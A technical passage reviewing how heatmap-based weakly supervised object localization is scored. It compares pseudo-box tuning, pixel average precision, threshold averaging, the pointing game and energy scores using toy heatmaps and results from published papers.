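Whether using an existing RPN counts as weak supervision depends on the goal. It is fine for saving labelling work on a new dataset. But if the goal is to measure how much localization a network can learn from class labels alone, RPN boxes add location information that the experiment should exclude, even if they are used only to choose a model and a threshold.

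If a program can draw boxes good enough for tuning, a user may not need the WSOL method, a problem similar to the one the few-shot baseline raises. On ImageNet, CLIP's pseudo-boxes have a mean IoU of 64.4, while the best of the eight methods, SAT, reaches 62.8. On CUB, the RPN's boxes score 71.2, higher than every method except SAT. These comparisons are rough because the pseudo-box scores are for the held-out images and the methods' scores are for the test images. But *TeD-Loc* also reports that CLIP heatmaps, given the true class, are hits on 74.2% of ImageNet images and 92.8% of CUB images without further training. Both figures are above SAT's scores in the rerun.

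This objection doesn't apply to someone who wants to compare heatmaps from a particular classifier. The pseudo-boxes then only set τ, so it doesn't matter that they would locate objects better.

However, pseudo-boxes shouldn't replace human boxes for the final score. On the held-out CUB images, Murtaza and colleagues found that CAM agreed more closely with the CLIP boxes than with the human ones. CLIP's boxes also come from a heatmap, so the two may share some mistakes.

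### What recent papers use

The pseudo-box protocol doesn't seem to have replaced the older one, even among the people who proposed it. In *TeD-Loc*, Murtaza and colleagues say they strictly follow the 2020 protocol, with its human boxes on the held-out images, and evaluate the heatmaps at multiple thresholds. They also say that TeD-Loc doesn't rely on "thresholds derived from ground-truth data". These statements are hard to reconcile, because they score TeD-Loc with MaxBoxAcc and don't mention another source for τ.

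Other papers from 2025 vary just as much. Statheros and colleagues tuned CLARiTy's boxes on held-out human annotations, Wall and colleagues thresholded every heatmap with Otsu's method, and Sun and colleagues used a fixed 45% of the maximum. Before comparing scores from two of these papers, a reader would have to check which labels were used to choose the model and which to choose τ. Papers could make this easier by stating both next to each score.

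## Measures without a single threshold

MaxBoxAcc and Peak-IoU score a heatmap only at its best threshold. Other measures combine the scores from every threshold into one number or use no threshold. The evaluator doesn't have to choose τ for these measures, but they can still rank the same heatmaps differently.

### Pixel precision and recall

If the test images have masks, the evaluator can skip the box and compare pixels directly. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* defines two quantities for this:

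PxPrec(τ) = (object pixels with a value of at least τ) / (all pixels with a value of at least τ)

PxRec(τ) = (object pixels with a value of at least τ) / (all object pixels)

Pixel precision is the share of the thresholded region that lies on the object. Pixel recall is the share of the object that the region covers. Lowering τ never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision. These are the values for heatmaps A and B:

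| Threshold τ | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Pixel average precision (PxAP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

PxAP = Σₗ PxPrec(τₗ) · [PxRec(τₗ) − PxRec(τₗ₋₁)]

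The thresholds run from highest to lowest, so each term is the recall gained at a new threshold times the precision there. Heatmap A covers the whole object before any background passes, so its PxAP is 1.0. Heatmap B gains 16 of its 36 object pixels at a precision of 1 and the other 20 at a precision of 0.5625:

PxAP = (16/36) × 1 + (20/36) × 0.5625 = 0.76

For a single image, PxAP depends only on the order of the heatmap's pixel values. Taking the square root of every value in A does not change that order, so PxAP stays at 1.0.

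A heatmap with the same value everywhere gives no information about where the objects are, but it still gets a PxAP equal to the share of pixels that belong to objects, which is 0.36 in the toy image. The centred blob is a harder baseline to beat. Its mPxAP, the mean PxAP across classes, is 46.7% on OpenImages and 55.9% on CUB, compared with 60.5% and 70.8% for CAM. The blob's width doesn't affect its score, because widening it doesn't change the order in which pixels are ranked.

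### Averaging over thresholds

Another way to avoid choosing τ is to compute the box IoU at every threshold from 0 to 1 and take the mean. Each IoU then counts in proportion to the range of thresholds that produces it:

Heatmap A: 0.10 × 0.56 + 0.05 × 1.00 + 0.35 × 0.44 + 0.50 × 0.11 = 0.32

Heatmap B: 0.25 × 0.56 + 0.35 × 0.44 + 0.40 × 0.11 = 0.34

B now scores higher, although only A can produce a perfect box. A produces that box only for thresholds between 0.10 and 0.15, which is just 5% of the range. B's boxes are never very good, but its values are higher, so its boxes shrink more slowly as τ rises.

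An average over τ therefore rewards high values as well as a good ranking. Taking the square root of every value in A raises its average from 0.32 to 0.42, well above B's. Higher roots push it towards 0.56, because nearly every threshold then gives the same oversized 8×8 box.

The average also depends on the range of thresholds it covers. Half of A's range lies above 0.5, where only the central 2×2 square passes, but few people would choose such a high threshold for a CAM heatmap. If the average covers only thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3, A is ahead again, by 0.58 to 0.53.

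The full average is the IoU expected from picking τ at random between 0 and 1. It could be useful for judging how much a poor choice of τ would lower IoU, but it isn't a threshold-free measure of how well a heatmap separates object from background.

### Region-CAM's averages

*Region-CAM* reports both kinds of score for several methods. Its own method adds up positive gradients from several network layers, groups pixels with similar features into regions, and gives each pixel its region's average value. This tends to produce large, evenly bright areas. LayerCAM, an earlier method, also combines several layers but doesn't average over regions.

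The table gives mIoU on the PASCAL VOC training images and Top-1 localization accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The averages cover thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The single-threshold ImageNet scores for the three older methods come from earlier papers, and Region-CAM's score uses a threshold of 35% of the heatmap's maximum.

| Method | VOC: best τ | VOC: average over τ | ImageNet: single τ | ImageNet: average over τ |
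|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.51 | 26.78 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 44.83 | 25.64 | 43.6 | 26.62 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.61 | 26.75 | 45.4 | 28.90 |
| LayerCAM | 54.02 | 26.59 | 47.2 | 27.31 |
| Region-CAM | 60.12 | 38.39 | 51.7 | 35.50 |

LayerCAM beats CAM by 7.5 points on VOC at the best threshold but falls 0.2 points behind on the average across thresholds. On ImageNet, it drops below Grad-CAM++. According to the paper, this happens because only a few points in a LayerCAM heatmap have high values and most of the object has low ones, so raising the threshold quickly removes most of the object. The same effect puts A behind B, and it is weak evidence of whether LayerCAM ranks object pixels above background.

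Region-CAM's lead over LayerCAM on VOC grows from 6.1 points at the best threshold to 11.8 when scores are averaged over thresholds. The larger lead is probably due in large part to Region-CAM's evenly bright regions. But Region-CAM also leads at the best threshold, so they can't explain the whole lead. Averaging within regions changes the ranking of the pixels, and on VOC it raised the best mIoU from 54.09% to 60.12%.

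A similar issue affects the paper's occlusion test, which is meant to show whether the heatmap highlights the pixels the classifier relies on. The test hides every pixel where the heatmap exceeds 85% of its peak and measures how far classification accuracy falls. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.2% with Region-CAM but only to 68.5% with LayerCAM. A heatmap with large bright regions probably hides more of the image at this threshold, so the comparison would be more convincing if every method hid the same number of pixels.

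### PxAP over many images

PxAP depends partly on how a method scales its heatmaps, because the evaluator pools the pixels from all images before ranking them. Suppose one image has heatmap A and another has the square root of A, and each has a PxAP of 1.0 on its own. In the pooled ranking, the background ring in the second image, at 0.32, comes before the outer ring of the object in the first, at 0.15, so the pooled PxAP is only 0.92.

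Normalization can therefore change PxAP, even though it leaves the order within each image alone. Kim and colleagues tested this on OpenImages with the four rules from the normalization section. These are mean PxAP scores over three networks, in percent:

| Method | Min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 60.01 | 61.37 | 57.21 | 60.62 |
| HaS | 57.39 | 59.18 | 55.54 | 58.59 |
| ACoL | 56.26 | 55.74 | 52.14 | 57.00 |
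| SPG | 59.11 | 60.37 | 56.62 | 59.87 |
| ADL | 56.88 | 57.75 | 54.49 | 57.05 |
| CutMix | 59.45 | 61.32 | 57.10 | 60.36 |

The six methods rank in the same order under every rule, but their scores change by as much as 4.9 points depending on the rule. CAM's score varies by 4.2 points, more than the 3.8 points separating the best and worst methods under min-max. Comparing scores from papers that use different rules could therefore be misleading. For example, ADL with max normalization scores higher than CAM with PaS.

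The order of the methods seems to be stable because of the dataset more than the measure. On CUB, the earlier rerun with max normalization, also scored with mPxAP, moved CutMix ahead of CAM. Kim and colleagues point out that low outliers vary less on OpenImages. With VGG16, the maxima of the OpenImages heatmaps vary about 18 times as much as their minima, compared with 11 or 12 times on the other two datasets. This may be why max normalization does best on OpenImages for five of the six methods and IVR improves scores less than on CUB.

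IVR with a percentile of 0 is the same as min-max. Kim and colleagues say that raising the percentile above 0 steadily lowered the score on the held-out images, yet the 5th percentile, which they used for the table, beats min-max for all six methods on the test images. These results seem to conflict. When they also clamped the classifier's negative weights, min-max did best on OpenImages, with IVR slightly behind.

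### Masks, large objects and the missing τ

PxAP needs masks, which take more work to draw than boxes. Treating every pixel in a human-drawn box as part of the object would penalize a heatmap for correctly leaving out the background in the corners, so the 2020 audit kept a box measure for ImageNet. For the 1,000 held-out CUB photographs, Choe and colleagues drew the masks automatically with a segmentation model trained on 3,362 labelled birds. Its masks scored a PxAP of 89.0% against human ones on the CUB test images. Masks of this quality are good enough for choosing settings, but probably not for computing the final score.

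Pooling also gives large objects more weight. Suppose one 100×100-pixel image contains a 60×60 object and another contains a 10×10 object. If the heatmaps cover the large object perfectly and are zero everywhere else, PxAP is 0.98. If they cover only the small object perfectly, PxAP is 0.21. The hit rate is 50% in both cases, because the heatmaps locate one of the two objects.

mPxAP averages over classes, which keeps classes of large objects from dominating those of small ones. Within a class, though, a close-up of a duck still outweighs a distant one. Computing PxAP for each image and then averaging would weight images equally and remove the effect of scaling differences between them, but it would no longer test whether a single τ works for the whole dataset.

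Object size is also a concern in salient object detection, the task of outlining whatever stands out most in a picture. *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025) proposes an evaluation approach that aims to remove the influence of object size. It also notes that the field has no universally representative measure.

Finally, users can't choose τ from PxAP alone. A and its square root both have a PxAP of 1.0 but need different thresholds. Choe and colleagues prefer precision and recall to a single IoU because users can choose the trade-off that suits them. To make that choice, users need the precision-recall curve with the thresholds marked, not just the area under it.

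### Gradient-based heatmaps on OpenImages

Researchers can use PxAP to compare heatmaps with very different textures without choosing a threshold for each. Choe and colleagues used mPxAP to compare CAM with six gradient-based heatmaps on OpenImages. These six start from plain gradients or guided backprop, either alone or combined with Integrated Gradients or with SmoothGrad, which averages the results over noisy copies of the image.

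The table gives the means over three networks, in percent. The paper's text quotes slightly different figures, which it calls PxAP.

| Heatmap | mPxAP, from the table | PxAP, from the text |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 60.5 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 57.5 | 57.1 |
| Plain gradients | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| Integrated Gradients with guided backprop | 54.6 | 53.9 |
| Guided backprop | 54.2 | 53.4 |
| Centred blob | 46.7 | – |
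| SmoothGrad with guided backprop | 44.9 | 43.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 44.4 | 49.6 |

CAM scores highest, and Integrated Gradients is 3 points behind. The two columns agree to within about a point except for SmoothGrad, where they differ by 5.2. SmoothGrad's table entry of 44.4 also looks wrong, because its scores for the three networks (49.1, 48.3 and 39.6) average 45.7. SmoothGrad ranks below the centred blob with either of those figures, but above it with the figure in the text. The only safe conclusion seems to be that SmoothGrad made localization worse.

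These scores are for heavily blurred heatmaps. Gradient heatmaps are speckled, so Choe and colleagues smoothed them with a blur size of 127, more than half the width of a typical 224-pixel input. They chose this setting on the held-out images with human masks, where more blur helped until the gains levelled off. Blurring changes how pixels rank by heatmap value, so it can change PxAP a great deal. It also removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes gradient heatmaps from CAM. The scores therefore measure how well the blurred heatmaps cover objects.

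The comparison may also favour CAM slightly, because every heatmap came from the networks that Choe and colleagues had used to evaluate CAM. Using the same networks keeps differences in training from affecting the result, but those networks may suit gradient heatmaps less well than they suit CAM.

### The pointing game

In the pointing game, an image is a hit if the heatmap's highest pixel falls inside the human-drawn box, and the score is the share of images that are hits. This measure needs no threshold or mask. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining computer vision models, still lists it among the usual measures.

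The pointing game score depends only on where the heatmap peaks, not on how much of the object it covers or how much background it includes. Heatmaps A and B both score a hit, as would a heatmap whose only bright pixel is on the object. A hit is also easy to get when the object is large or central. The centred blob, for example, scores one whenever the box contains the middle of the image.

The pointing game can rank methods very differently from IoU. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways of explaining networks that recognise actions in video. On the TPN network, a method that hides one patch of the video at a time had the highest pointing-game accuracy, 53%, but the lowest average IoU, 12%. The test used only 30 videos, and this method had 16 hits while the next best had 11, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The example still shows that a heatmap can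 have its peak in the right place and cover the object badly.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that IoU favours widespread heatmaps. A network may recognise an action from a person's face alone, but a heatmap covering only the face fills a small part of the box around the whole body, so its IoU is low. The pointing game counts that heatmap as correct. But neither measure works when the evidence is outside the box. For "cricket bowling", several methods highlighted the wicket, which is a reasonable clue but lies outside the box around the person.

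### How much of the heatmap is in the box

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, extended the pointing game to use all of the heatmap's values. Their energy-based version is the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the human box:

Energy score = (sum of values inside the box) / (sum of all values)

(The formula printed in their paper has the same expression above and below the line, which would always give 1, but the text makes the intention clear.)

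Heatmap A has a total of 15.8, of which 13 is inside the box, so its score is 0.82. B scores 16.2/23.2, or 0.70. This measure penalizes background heat that the pointing game ignores, but it doesn't require the heatmap to cover the object, so a heatmap with one bright pixel inside the box and zeros everywhere else gets a perfect score.

The energy score also favors sharp peaks, while an average over τ penalizes them. Squaring every value in A raises its energy score from 0.82 to 0.96, and taking the square root lowers it to 0.70. Adding a positive constant to every value lowers the score, so min-max normalization can lower the score of a heatmap with one very low pixel. The score requires non-negative values, and many methods set negative ones to zero first.

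A uniform heatmap scores the share of the image that the box fills, so large objects make high scores easier to get. Wang and colleagues therefore left out images in which the object filled more than half the frame. On 500 of the remaining ImageNet images, Score-CAM scored much higher than Grad-CAM. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how much the part of the image it highlights raises the class score.

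Two later papers repeated the comparison. Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, used 2,000 random ImageNet images, while Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, used all the correctly classified ones with a single box. The energy scores are in percent:

| Paper | Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score-CAM* | VGG16 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 63.7 |
| *SS-CAM* | VGG16 | 39.95 | 40.16 | 40.10 |
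| *SUNY* | VGG16 | 57.68 | 61.31 | 64.25 |
| *SUNY* | InceptionV3 | 66.35 | 65.93 | 65.94 |
| *SUNY* | ResNet50 | 59.84 | 61.74 | 66.72 |

Score-CAM's 15.6-point lead over Grad-CAM shrinks to 0.2 points in *SS-CAM* and 6.6 in *SUNY*, all on VGG16. *SS-CAM* didn't exclude large objects, which should have raised the scores, but they are lower, so something besides the choice of images probably differed too, such as how the heatmaps were rescaled. In *SUNY*, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead of Score-CAM on InceptionV3 but well behind it on the other two networks, so a result from one network may not carry over to another.

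### Other ways to use the raw values

Wall and colleagues also measured the distance between the heatmap's centre of mass and that of the human mask, using the raw heatmap so that Otsu's threshold didn't affect the result. This shows whether the heatmap is in roughly the right place, but not whether it has the right size or shape. A and B both have a distance of zero. So does a heatmap with the same value everywhere, because the object is in the centre of the image.

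*Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* describes several standard measures, including mean absolute error. This measure compares every pixel with an ideal heatmap that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The average difference is 0.26 for A and 0.27 for B, where lower is better. A's perfect ranking gives it almost no advantage, because most of its object pixels are far below 1.

### Which changes affect each measure

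The table shows whether each of four changes can alter a method's score on a test set with many images. The results apply when the heatmaps have no negative values and the evaluator doesn't rescale them after the change. The last change raises some background pixels but keeps them below the heatmap's peak.

| Measure | Doubling the values in one heatmap | Square root in every heatmap | Square root in only some heatmaps | Brighter background |
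|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBoxAcc, Peak-IoU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| PxAP, mPxAP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average over τ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pointing game | No | No | No | No |
| Energy score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centre-of-mass distance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean absolute error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Max or min-max normalization would undo the doubling, but neither would undo the square root.
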